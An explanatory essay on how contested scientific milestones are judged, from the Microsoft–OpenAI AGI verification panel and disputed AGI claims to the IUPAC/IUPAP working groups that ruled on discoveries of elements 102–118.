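# Precedents for Judging Contested Scientific and Technological Milestones, and What They Offer a Panel on AGI

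## Who decides that a scientific or technical milestone has been reached

A milestone claim is a public claim that someone has reached a named threshold of discovery or capability, usually for the first time. The claimant might be a laboratory reporting a new chemical element or a company announcing a machine that beats all others at some task. Some fields also have an arbiter, a person or body whose rulings on such claims other people accept. Without an arbiter, a claim can stay in dispute for years, and the public may have nothing closer to a verdict than the claimant's own announcement.

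In October 2025, OpenAI and its long-standing investor Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two companies rewrote their agreement six months later, and the new version appears to omit the panel.

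### The AGI clause and its panel

The arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI dates to July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it planned to cover its costs by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not cover AGI itself. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the companies' agreement included for many years a clause that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was achieved. The 36-page 2019 contract stayed private until spring 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the future of OpenAI. Its definition of AGI, quoted in the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter.

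That definition is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and the human to beat could be an average worker or the best in the trade. OpenAI's 2019 announcement also describes a much more demanding standard, a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, done as well as a human or better. A system that cannot do physical work, such as laying pipe, might therefore meet Fortune's version of the definition but not the charter's.

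In December 2024, The Information, a technology news outlet that Willison quotes at second hand, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies. Under it, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This test is more definite than the charter, but it measures something different. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertisements could meet it, while a system that did most human work might not, if competition pushed the price of that work down to its cost. Because the test required only the ability to generate the profits, somebody would still have had to judge a forecast.

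Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reported that observers saw this as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. By then Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI stood to gain from its own decision, which is enough to explain why Microsoft wanted an outside judge.

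Under the terms described in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, including models built after AGI, now ran through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. The stakes of that decision were therefore smaller than under the original clause, though still large.

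The published wording also gave the panel a role only after OpenAI declared AGI. It gave neither Microsoft nor anyone else a way to request a ruling on a system that OpenAI had chosen not to call AGI. The panel could therefore guard only against premature claims, which were probably the right concern because OpenAI had to make payments until AGI was verified.

The public learned little else. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out within days that the companies had given no clear definition, no criteria and no indication of who would serve. OpenAI's announcement also does not specify what evidence the panel could demand, whether it could test a model itself, whether its reasons would be public, or whether the losing side could appeal. The contract may cover all of this without the public knowing, as the 2019 contract became public only through a lawsuit. The Decoder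 also noted that both chief executives had publicly doubted the concept of AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called it "not a super useful term", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

When OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, in February 2026, it and Microsoft sought to reassure people about their existing deal. *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but still did not give the definition or describe the process. The terms changed two months later. On 27 April, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's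 licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also read the phrase about progress as an apparent reference to that clause.

That inference got strong support in September 2026 from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had signed the 2019 announcement. When OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When someone at the briefing asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger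 attached to it, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from the news site The New Stack. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field.

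The kind of claim the panel was meant for came about four months after the panel lost its purpose. The October 2025 terms might not have covered it anyway, because a statement of personal belief that left the decision to customers may not have counted as a declaration by OpenAI.

Searches in early December 2026 found no other panel set up to rule on AGI claims, though a private contract could provide for one that the searches missed. The closest bodies do different work. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, is meant to give governments a shared body of evidence for making policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led body that would vet the most advanced models for safety before release. Constantin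 (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, compares it to the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The United States already has a review before release, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, describes it as voluntary and not a form of clearance, and adds that Europe has no check at that stage.

### Three questions inside one claim

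A claim that a milestone such as AGI has been reached usually raises three separate questions, and people who seem to disagree about the claim are often answering different ones.

One question is whether the reported result happened. Astra, for example, did score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but only in one of two setups. In this test, a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the evaluation itself, and the AGI Society's review gives both results. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. A claimant who reported only one of these scores would be accurate but would omit a condition that changed the result by 37 points.

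Accepting all of Astra's scores still leaves open whether a system with those scores is an AGI. ARC Prize itself cautions that a perfect score on its test would not prove that a system is one. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found that the researchers he interviewed disagreed widely, but little of their disagreement was about what current models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived some years ago, when models mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who championed AGI before companies took up the term, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole Internet first. More testing will not settle their disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas wants the term to refer to breadth and Bach wants it to refer to efficiency in learning.

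Even a claimant with a fairly clear definition may not report the evidence that bears on it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the company has a benchmark for such work, called GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval.

*Who gets the credit?* Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Independent mathematicians had not yet examined the proof when the AGI Society published its review, but one can already ask which system's abilities it would demonstrate. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society rightly concludes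 in its review that a result several systems achieve together is not evidence that one of them can do it all. In older sciences, the question of credit more often concerns two laboratories with overlapping results, and national pride can make it the most bitter of the three questions.

The questions call for different kinds of judge. People with access to the instruments and raw data should judge whether something happened. Assigning credit requires a rule about priority and a reliable record of dates. Judging whether a threshold has been reached requires a criterion, a stated condition that a claim must satisfy, preferably written down before the claim is made. A criterion need not be deep to be useful. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence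 of generality. Even someone who thinks the list is badly chosen can know exactly what would satisfy it. Nobody has published anything comparable for the charter's definition, and the AGI Society's review concludes that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists.

### Evidence and the two kinds of error

An arbiter can err by accepting a false claim that a milestone has been reached or by rejecting a true one. Under the October 2025 terms, a false acceptance would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue too soon, and a false rejection would have kept OpenAI paying for too long, so neither company could be neutral about how strict the standard should be.

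Claims to be first deserve more suspicion than a test's reliability might suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that one milestone claim in ten is true, and that an arbiter's test passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are true, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are false, and 90 of those also pass. Half of the accepted claims are therefore false, even though the test is right 90% of the time.

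The usual remedy is replication by someone other than the claimant. If the example includes a second test with the same error rates, and a claim must pass both, 81 true claims and 9 false ones get through, so nine in ten accepted claims are true. But the arbiter also rejects 19 true claims instead of 10. These figures assume that the two tests fail independently. If a model saw the test questions during training, a second laboratory that uses the same questions will get the same inflated score, and the repetition adds almost nothing. Replication also requires access, and an outsider can hardly repeat a result from a model that the company has not released.

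Mathematics has a stronger check, called formal verification. A person or an AI system rewrites a theorem and its proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a widely used language of this kind, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and from axioms that anyone can list. This makes it very unlikely that a faulty proof will be accepted. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of something weaker than the announced result. Most of the dispute over AGI is about the same question, whether what someone has shown matches what they announced.

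### Arbiters in other fields

Other fields have had more practice at judging milestones. The international unions of chemists and physicists (IUPAC and IUPAP) set up the Transfermium Working Group, which wrote criteria for the discovery of a new chemical element. Later joint working parties applied those criteria to particular laboratories' claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes for seven famous problems, waits two years after a solution's refereed publication and considers whether mathematicians have generally accepted it. When OpenAI's AI wrote a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, a committee of outside experts examined it. No committee judged Google's 2019 claim of quantum supremacy, meaning that its quantum computer had done a calculation out of practical reach for ordinary computers, and rivals disputed it publicly. Some makers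 of secret technology have let inspectors examine it under a promise of confidentiality. People have often used contests or wagers to settle claims about machines that play games, talk or drive, and both sides had to accept the terms beforehand.

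## The criteria for discovering a chemical element

An atom's element is determined by its atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus. Uranium has 92 and fermium has 100. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and a nuclide is a nucleus with a particular number of protons and neutrons. Every known element beyond fermium was made in a laboratory, and its atoms often last for seconds or less. "Discovery" is a slightly odd word for this, and Greenwood (1997), in *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111*, prefers "synthesis" and "characterisation". Characterisation has caused most of the trouble.

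### Making a few atoms and recognising them

Physicists make a heavy nucleus by firing a beam of lighter nuclei at a thin target, in the hope that a nucleus from the beam will fuse with one in the target. The merged nucleus has the protons of both, so plutonium (94 protons) and neon (10) can give element 104. It also has so much surplus energy that it nearly always splits in two at once. Occasionally it loses energy by emitting a few neutrons instead, and survives.

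Greenwood describes two versions of the method. Hot fusion uses light projectiles, such as carbon or neon, on heavy radioactive targets, and it works up to about element 106. Past that point the merged nucleus is so hot that it tends to lose protons as well, which makes it a different element. The nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, proposed cold fusion, which uses heavier projectiles, such as chromium or iron, on lead or bismuth targets. Lead and bismuth nuclei are unusually tightly bound, so the merged nucleus has much less energy to shed.

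Many of the surviving nuclei emit an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) and become the element two places lower. The product may decay in the same way, forming a chain. When physicists from Berkeley and Livermore in California made element 106 in 1974, they saw it decay to element 104 and then to element 102. They already knew the decay energies and half-lives of those two nuclides, so they could infer that the chain had started with element 106. Spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits on its own, is easy to detect but is a poor way to identify an element, because the fragments usually reveal little about the original nucleus.

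A single good decay chain can be persuasive. In 1982 the GSI laboratory at Darmstadt, in West Germany, fired iron at bismuth to make element 109 and got one atom. Wilkinson, Wapstra and colleagues (1993) later reviewed the evidence in *Discovery of the transfermium elements*. A rough measurement put the atom's mass number (protons plus neutrons) at 264, give or take 13. The atom emitted an alpha particle, and the same spot in the detector then recorded a second alpha decay and a fission, the only fission in the experiment. The later part of that sequence matched only a known decay route of element 107. The reviewers found this convincing, although Darmstadt had reported two more atoms by the time they ruled.

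### A Cold War dispute and a neutral group

The first serious dispute concerned element 102. An international team working in Stockholm claimed it in 1957 and named it nobelium. Berkeley repeated the experiment with a stronger beam and found only background, then announced its own discovery of an isotope (a variety of an element with a particular number of neutrons) with a half-life of about three seconds. Dubna measured the same isotope's half-life as about fifty seconds. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that Berkeley had probably seen an excited form of fermium, and they credited the discovery to two Dubna papers from 1966, though the element kept its Stockholm name.

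The conflict over elements 104 and 105 was worse. Greenwood calls it "a bitter cold-war dispute". Berkeley and Dubna each claimed to have discovered both elements and proposed names for them, and the rival names spread through the literature along national lines. In 1974 the two unions appointed a committee of three Americans, three Soviet members and three people from other countries. It was supposed to urge the laboratories to exchange representatives and repeat the experiments in their presence. The committee never met, which Greenwood attributes partly to its composition.

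*Criteria for the Discovery of Chemical Elements* (Lefort, Hoff and colleagues, 1976) proposed that the basic test should be proof of an atomic number different from all known ones. But Glenn Seaborg of Berkeley was a coauthor, and criteria that a claimant helped write are unlikely to settle that claimant's dispute.

In 1985 the physicists' union, IUPAP, proposed a new group with no members from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany, the three countries with major laboratories in the field. This became the nine-member Transfermium Working Group. It first wrote criteria in close consultation with the laboratories at Berkeley, Dubna and Darmstadt, which agreed to the main points. Claimants that have endorsed the criteria have less ground to object to them if they lose. The group then applied the criteria without discussing its verdicts with the laboratories, which it contacted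 only to ask factual questions.

The separation was not complete. The group's first report, *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element* (Wapstra, 1991), admits that nobody could judge a criterion without trying it on real examples. The members therefore ran "shadow" exercises on past cases, where possible ones with undisputed priority. They learned a good deal from identifications that later proved wrong.

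### What the group required

The group defined discovery as "the experimental demonstration, beyond reasonable doubt", that a nuclide exists with an atomic number "not identified before" and lasts for at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. That is roughly how long a nucleus takes to acquire its outer electrons. Those electrons give an element its chemistry, and the group doubted that it made sense to speak of an element without them. The evidence could be chemical, physical or both. A claimant did not have to know the exact atomic number, as long as it was certainly new. A mistake about the mass number did not necessarily invalidate the claim, a provision that became important for element 104.

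"Reasonable doubt" is vague, as Wapstra concedes. Experts had sometimes felt no doubt about reports that were wrong, and in one case they had raised sensible doubts that rested on an accident. The group responded by explaining at length what each kind of evidence can show. Experimenters have to describe their product well enough for others to recognise it and show that it is a new element. Many measurements help with the description but hardly help to show that the element is new.

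| Evidence | What it can establish about the atomic number |
|---|---|
| Characteristic X-rays | Sufficient alone if the measurement is unambiguous, because the energies identify the element that emitted them |
| Decay into a known nuclide | Excellent, if the descendant is securely identified and timing, position or intensity ties it to its parent |
| Chemical behaviour | Excellent, and possible even with single atoms |
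| Yield at different beam energies | Useful for working out which particles the merged nucleus lost, but weak in unexplored territory |
| Mass measurement | Gives protons and neutrons together, and almost nothing about protons alone |
| Half-life | Rarely identifies an element, though it can exclude candidates |
| Spontaneous fission | A sensitive means of detection, but most of its features do not identify the element |

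The group would have preferred not to recognise an element until someone had reproduced the data, preferably in another laboratory and by another technique, but detecting even one atom can take immense labour. It therefore allowed an exception when the data left no reasonable doubt, for instance because they contained many internal cross-checks, and when repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden. Repeating the same procedure on the same material had some value but could not count as full confirmation, since it might well repeat the same unsuspected error.

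Deciding who discovered an element first was a different kind of problem. One laboratory might publish suggestive evidence, and another might later add evidence that is also inadequate alone but conclusive when combined with the first. In a variation of this case, a third laboratory publishes a complete proof between the two. Wapstra gives these examples but no general rule for deciding who made the discovery. For each element, the group would instead write a "discovery profile", a chronological account of what each paper had contributed, and divide the credit where naming one winner would be unfair. "An absolute priority would often equate to an absolute injustice", the members wrote. They also thought it absurd to give all the credit to whichever of two independent groups submitted slightly earlier.

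Wilkinson and colleagues credited both Berkeley and Dubna with discovering element 103, through work spread over a decade. Berkeley's 1961 paper was an important step but left doubts. Several Dubna papers then brought the discovery close to certainty, and a 1971 Berkeley paper removed the remaining doubt.

### Element 104, from the measurements to the ruling

In 1964 the Dubna group fired neon at plutonium, and a moving nickel belt carried the products past glass detectors that recorded fission tracks. One product had a half-life of about 0.3 seconds, and the group assigned it to element 104 with mass number 260. The group had evidence for this assignment, since the yield varied with beam energy roughly as expected and control runs with other combinations of beam and target did not produce it.

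The fission activity that Dubna reported in 1964 does not exist. Dubna's later experiments gave shorter half-lives for the isotope it had claimed, and the best value is now about 0.02 seconds. A 1985 Dubna paper suggested that helium used for cooling had carried fermium, which also fissions, to the nearest detectors. Wilkinson and colleagues ruled that the 1964 work had not proved the formation of element 104, but credited it with prompting the chemical experiments that followed.

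Those experiments relied on a difference predicted by the periodic table. Element 103 ends the actinide series, whose chlorides hardly evaporate, while element 104 should behave more like hafnium, whose chloride evaporates much more easily. The Dubna chemists converted atoms from the target into chlorides within a fraction of a second, and nitrogen carried the vapour along a heated four-metre tube to fission detectors. They recorded four fissions at 250 °C and ten at 300 °C, even though they used less than a quarter as much beam at 300 °C. A second set of experiments produced more than sixty fissions, but none when the chemists replaced a third of the tube with potassium chloride, which traps chlorides of hafnium's type. Greenwood explains that the fissions must have come from 104, because plutonium and neon cannot make anything heavier and no lighter element that fissions spontaneously forms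 a volatile chloride.

The chemists originally believed they were following the 0.3-second activity, and had written that their data ruled out a half-life of 3.7 seconds. They later decided that they must have seen a different isotope, with mass number 259 and a half-life of about three seconds. The working group reanalysed both sets of old results. The first set fitted this explanation badly, with only a few per cent probability of agreement with any half-life above two seconds, though the group thought a plausible adjustment would raise that considerably. The second set gave a best half-life of 2.1 seconds, with a margin of error wide enough to be consistent with the three-second isotope. Wilkinson and colleagues treated the half-life as secondary. In their view, the element was identified by the fact that fissioning atoms passed through the tube when element 104 could be present and did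 not when only lighter products could form.

Berkeley's evidence was more straightforward. In 1969 its physicists fired carbon at californium and used a rotating wheel to carry the products past alpha detectors, which recorded an activity with a half-life of 4.5 seconds. They then moved the detectors away from the wheel to look for daughter nuclei that had recoiled onto them, and found the expected isotope of element 102 in the right quantity. Four years later a group at Oak Ridge in Tennessee confirmed the identification by detecting thirteen X-rays.

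The working group called the two achievements "essentially contemporaneous" and divided the credit. The journals received the papers close together, but the dates did not require the group to divide the credit. Dubna's detailed chemical paper arrived in October 1968, Berkeley's in May 1969 and Dubna's second chemical paper in August 1969. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the October paper made Dubna's case probable and the August paper proved it. Berkeley's proof therefore arrived about three months before Dubna's, but about seven months after Dubna's October paper.

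### What the laboratories answered

*Pure and Applied Chemistry* published the replies together in *Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'* (Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues, 1993). Writing for Berkeley, Albert Ghiorso and Seaborg called the report "riddled with errors of omission and commission". They complained that only two of the nine members represented the chemists' union, IUPAC. Their angriest passage concerned element 104. They argued that Dubna had for years based its claim on an activity that did not exist, and that the group had supported the claim with conclusions that nobody at Dubna had drawn at the time. To do so, the group had relied on an unpublished document and on calculations that one of its members made with I. Zvara, the Dubna chemist whose experiments were in question.

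The definition answers part of Berkeley's complaint, because it allows a claimant to be wrong about the mass number. On the group's reading, Dubna had the right element and the wrong isotope. The complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because an arbiter that goes over old data with one claimant should offer the same to the other. But Berkeley overstated its case when it said that it had never had the advantage of such a re-evaluation. For element 103, the group had recalibrated Berkeley's 1961 measurements with modern values and used the result to reject one of Dubna's criticisms.

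The members replied that they had no connection with any of the laboratories and had not cared who made the discoveries. They had sent each laboratory a list of the publications they knew of and invited additions. They conceded six misprints and changed none of their conclusions. They declined to answer the scientific criticisms point by point, so they did not address the objection about Zvara's calculations.

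The other two laboratories objected less. Dubna thought that the report undervalued some of its papers on elements 103, 104 and 105, but felt obliged to respect the outcome because it had cooperated. Darmstadt accepted the conclusions with one reservation, about element 108. The group had given Darmstadt the major credit while acknowledging Dubna's work, but Darmstadt argued that detecting descendants alone cannot identify a new element (Ghiorso and colleagues).

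### The separate quarrel over names

Under IUPAC's naming rules, accepting a name implies no claim to priority of discovery. Since 1990, however, the rules had also recognised that discoverers may suggest names, and the laboratories treated this as their reward. The working group did not deal with names and hoped the laboratories would propose them jointly. Darmstadt and Dubna reached agreement, but Berkeley and Dubna did not.

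IUPAC's 1994 list added to the confusion by moving names from one element to another. Rutherfordium, Berkeley's choice for element 104, went to element 106, and hahnium moved from 105 to 108. IUPAC had also decided that no element should be named after a living person, which ruled out seaborgium while Seaborg was alive. Greenwood reported dissent, particularly from the United States and Germany, and advised using atomic numbers until the unions settled the matter.

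| Element | Working group's ruling | Claimants' proposals | IUPAC list, 1994 | Agreed name, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Berkeley and Dubna | Rutherfordium (Berkeley), kurchatovium (Dubna) | Dubnium | Rutherfordium |
| 105 | Berkeley and Dubna | Hahnium (Berkeley), nielsbohrium (Dubna) | Joliotium | Dubnium |
| 106 | Berkeley–Livermore | Seaborgium | Rutherfordium | Seaborgium |
| 107 | Darmstadt | Nielsbohrium | Bohrium | Bohrium |
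| 108 | Mainly Darmstadt | Hassium | Hahnium | Hassium |
| 109 | Darmstadt | Meitnerium | Meitnerium | Meitnerium |

Both unions and the laboratories accepted the 1997 settlement, which dropped the rule about living people. *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2020) describes years of consultations and letters before that point, and says that the working group and the three laboratories never agreed on the discoveries themselves. The names thus came from a bargain, in which element 104 got the name that Berkeley preferred and element 105 was named after Dubna.

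### Why the 2020 revision refused a checklist

Joint working parties later used the 1991 criteria for elements 110 to 118. By 2016 newer methods were replacing those the criteria described, and the presidents of the two unions wanted the criteria revised before anyone claimed a heavier element. They set up a working group of six, with three members from each union. Some members came from Dubna, Berkeley and Darmstadt, which would have disqualified them from ruling on their own laboratories' claims. The unions saw no problem with this because the group would not judge any claims.

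Four of the group's six members were physicists. The group justified this by saying that physical methods had identified all of the last eighteen elements. Ghiorso and Seaborg would surely have disputed that, since they regarded element 101 as a classic chemical discovery. The group first met in May 2017 and delivered its text a year later. The unions published it as *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Provisional Report)* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2018), and IUPAC invited comments until 31 March 2019. The final version followed in August 2020.

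It keeps the 1991 definition, with some clarifications. The minimum lifetime, for example, excludes the short-lived merged nucleus that exists during a collision, even if it emits X-rays. If someone proves that an element is new without establishing its atomic number, naming should wait until the number is known. The criteria are much more detailed, with sections on decay chains, separators, precise mass measurement, X-rays, chemistry and statistical error.

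The provisional report rejected the idea that a panel could apply the longer list by counting the criteria a claim meets, and Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp* highlighted this. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a criterion in mathematics is a necessary and sufficient condition, whereas here a claim often needs to meet two or more criteria in combination. A panel must also weight most criteria according to the uncertainty of the measurement and the number of events behind it. New experimental methods may change both the list and the weights. The 1991 group had objected to a fixed code for a similar reason, warning that it would put research in a "strait jacket".

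Two older cases show how a checklist could mislead. Dubna's claim of 1964 came with a half-life, a yield curve and control runs, and would have scored respectably, but the activity was an artefact. When Wilkinson and colleagues assessed a similar claim for element 105, they recalled that the evidence for the artefact had also looked convincing. Darmstadt's claim to element 109 was right, but it rested on one atom and would have scored badly on any criterion that requires many events, such as a yield curve. The same problem will arise with elements 119 and 120, because Hofmann and colleagues expect experiments to produce only a few atoms in several months of irradiation.

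A checklist has one real advantage, which is that claimants can see in advance what they must do and a panel cannot quietly relax the requirements for one of them. Berkeley had accused the working group of applying its discovery profiles selectively, and a checklist would have left less room for that accusation. But it would also have led to the wrong answer in cases like those above, and predictability does not seem worth such errors.

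The judgement of a joint working party, a panel of independent experts who use the criteria as a guide, replaces the count. The panel weighs the evidence, combines results from different laboratories where necessary and draws up discovery profiles as before. Hofmann and colleagues also wrote guidance for experimenters and panels, and made the date of a discovery much more important than it had been in 1991. That date is the day the claimants submit their work for publication. If they change the paper substantially in revision, the later date may count instead. A short letter keeps its date only if it contains the necessary evidence or a fuller paper follows within about a year. If two claims are both convincing, the earlier should normally win. Hofmann and colleagues illustrated this with Amundsen, who reached the South Pole about a month before Scott.

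This departs from the view of the earlier group, which had thought it absurd to let a small difference in submission dates decide everything. But it might not have settled who discovered element 104. If only a complete proof counts, Berkeley's paper of May 1969 came first. However, the 2020 rules also give priority to an initial breakthrough that later experiments confirm in its essentials, and Dubna could have cited its paper of October 1968 as that breakthrough. A panel would still have had to decide whether ten fissions at 300 °C, reported with the wrong half-life, qualified.

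## How joint working parties ruled on claims to new elements

Between 1999 and 2016 the two unions appointed four joint working parties, which ruled on every element from 110 to 118. Paul Karol, a nuclear chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on all four. Claimants waited between six and thirteen years for recognition. The last rulings, at the end of 2015, caused enough trouble that the unions rewrote their procedure.

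### From a published claim to a name

Under the rules set out in Corish (2016), *Procedures for the Naming of a New Element*, the unions kept a list of ten scientists, five from each, who were ready to serve. When a claim needed a ruling, the two presidents agreed on a chair from the list, the chair proposed four more members, and both unions ratified the choice. The members had to come from different countries, none of them a claimant's, but according to the accompanying notes, excluding claimant countries had proved "virtually impossible".

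Few people understand research on new elements well enough to judge a claim, and most of them live in countries where that research is done. The five members of the panel that ruled on elements 114 and 116 in 2011, for example, were two Canadians, an American, an Italian and a Japanese scientist. The claims before them came from Dubna, from Livermore in California and from RIKEN, a research institute in Japan.

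Barber, Karol and colleagues (2011), in *Discovery of the elements with atomic numbers greater than or equal to 113*, describe how that panel worked. The laboratories had until 30 June 2007 to submit papers. The members did most of their reading and arguing by email, then met for three days in Vancouver in May 2008, with John Corish, a former president of IUPAC's inorganic chemistry division, as an observer. Afterwards they asked for clarification of some papers and had the deadline moved to 31 July 2008 so that they could use work published in the meantime. They excluded later work, although they admitted that some of it was "undoubtedly quite relevant". Their report appeared on 1 June 2011, almost four years after the original deadline.

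The panel worked from published papers and gave refereed ones much more weight than conference proceedings. Under the procedure Corish describes, the laboratories concerned could check a draft of the report for technical accuracy, usually while the journal's referees were reading it. IUPAC's inorganic chemistry committee and the executive committees of both unions then had to approve the report before IUPAC invited the successful laboratory to propose a name. At least fifteen experts refereed the name, and the public had five months to comment on it. Corish mentions no public comment period for rulings on discovery, such as the finding that Dubna and Livermore had discovered livermorium.

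### The rulings and their reasons

The first panel had four members, two from each union. In 2001 it credited Darmstadt with element 110 but asked for more evidence on 111 and 112. Darmstadt then reported three more atoms of element 111, and the panel accepted that claim in 2003. *On the Claims for Discovery of Elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116* (Karol, Nakahara and colleagues, 2003) also covers Darmstadt's work on 112 and Dubna's on 114 and 116. The panel found "high-quality data with plausible interpretations" but withheld credit for all three elements until further results confirmed them.

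The difficulty with element 112 was further down the decay chain. Darmstadt's atoms decayed through an isotope of rutherfordium (element 104), but the properties Darmstadt observed for that isotope did not match those recorded in other experiments. Later work resolved the contradiction by showing that the isotope exists in two forms with different half-lives. RIKEN had meanwhile repeated the main experiment, and the panel recognised element 112 in 2009.

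A more basic problem with Dubna's claims was that their decay chains contained no known nuclide, which the working parties wanted as an "anchor". Dubna's physicists, working with Livermore, had fired calcium-48 at heavy radioactive targets, and the products decayed through a series of nuclides that nobody had seen before, until one of them fissioned.

The 2011 panel got around this with cross-bombardment, which means making the same nuclide by different routes. Calcium has 20 protons, so with uranium (92) it should make element 112, with plutonium (94) element 114 and with curium (96) element 116. An atom of 116 that emits two alpha particles becomes an atom of 112. If that atom then decays with the same energy and lifetime as one made directly from uranium, the atomic numbers are consistent with each other. The argument assumes that the merged nucleus sheds neutrons but no protons. Barber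 and colleagues thought the evidence for this was good but said they would welcome more.

The routes met at copernicium-283, an isotope of element 112 on which earlier results conflicted. Dubna first reported that it fissioned with a half-life of about three minutes, but Berkeley looked for this activity and did not find it. Later Dubna experiments instead showed an alpha decay of about 9.5 MeV after a few seconds, and Darmstadt then found four atoms that behaved in much the same way. Barber and colleagues accepted the newer results and left the older ones unexplained. Once copernicium-283 counted as known, sixteen chains from plutonium and curium targets established element 114, and three chains established element 116. The panel pointed out that it had already based the discovery of element 111 on only two chains.

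The same report turned down claims to elements 113, 115 and 118. For 118, Dubna and Livermore had three decay chains that agreed very well with one another but contained no known nuclide. A fourth chain came in 2012, partly by luck, from an experiment on element 117. The berkelium target was decaying into californium, the target needed for 118, and by the end up to 28% of it had changed. The experiment produced one atom of 118, and its decay chain matched the earlier ones. In *Discovery of the element with atomic number Z = 118*, Karol, Barber and colleagues (2016) considered this chain together with three other experiments, two of them at Berkeley, that had produced the descendants of 118 by separate routes, and accepted the claim.

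| Element | Credited to | First atoms reported from experiments in | Recognised | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Darmstadt | 1994 | 2001 | 7 |
| 111 | Darmstadt | 1994 | 2003 | 9 |
| 112 | Darmstadt | 1996 | 2009 | 13 |
| 113 | RIKEN | 2004 | 2015 | 11 |
| 114 | Dubna–Livermore | 1998 | 2011 | 13 |
| 115 | Dubna–Livermore–Oak Ridge | 2003 | 2015 | 12 |
| 116 | Dubna–Livermore | 2000 | 2011 | 11 |
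| 117 | Dubna–Livermore–Oak Ridge | 2009 | 2015 | 6 |
| 118 | Dubna–Livermore | 2002 | 2015 | 13 |

The average delay is ten and a half years. Laboratories spent much of that time on experiments, since most of these claims were not convincing when first made. The first decay chain that Dubna reported for element 114, from late 1998, still has no settled explanation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it may have come from a different isotope of 114, or even from element 113. If it came from 113, Dubna made that element years before anyone claimed it, though nobody could have known this at the time.

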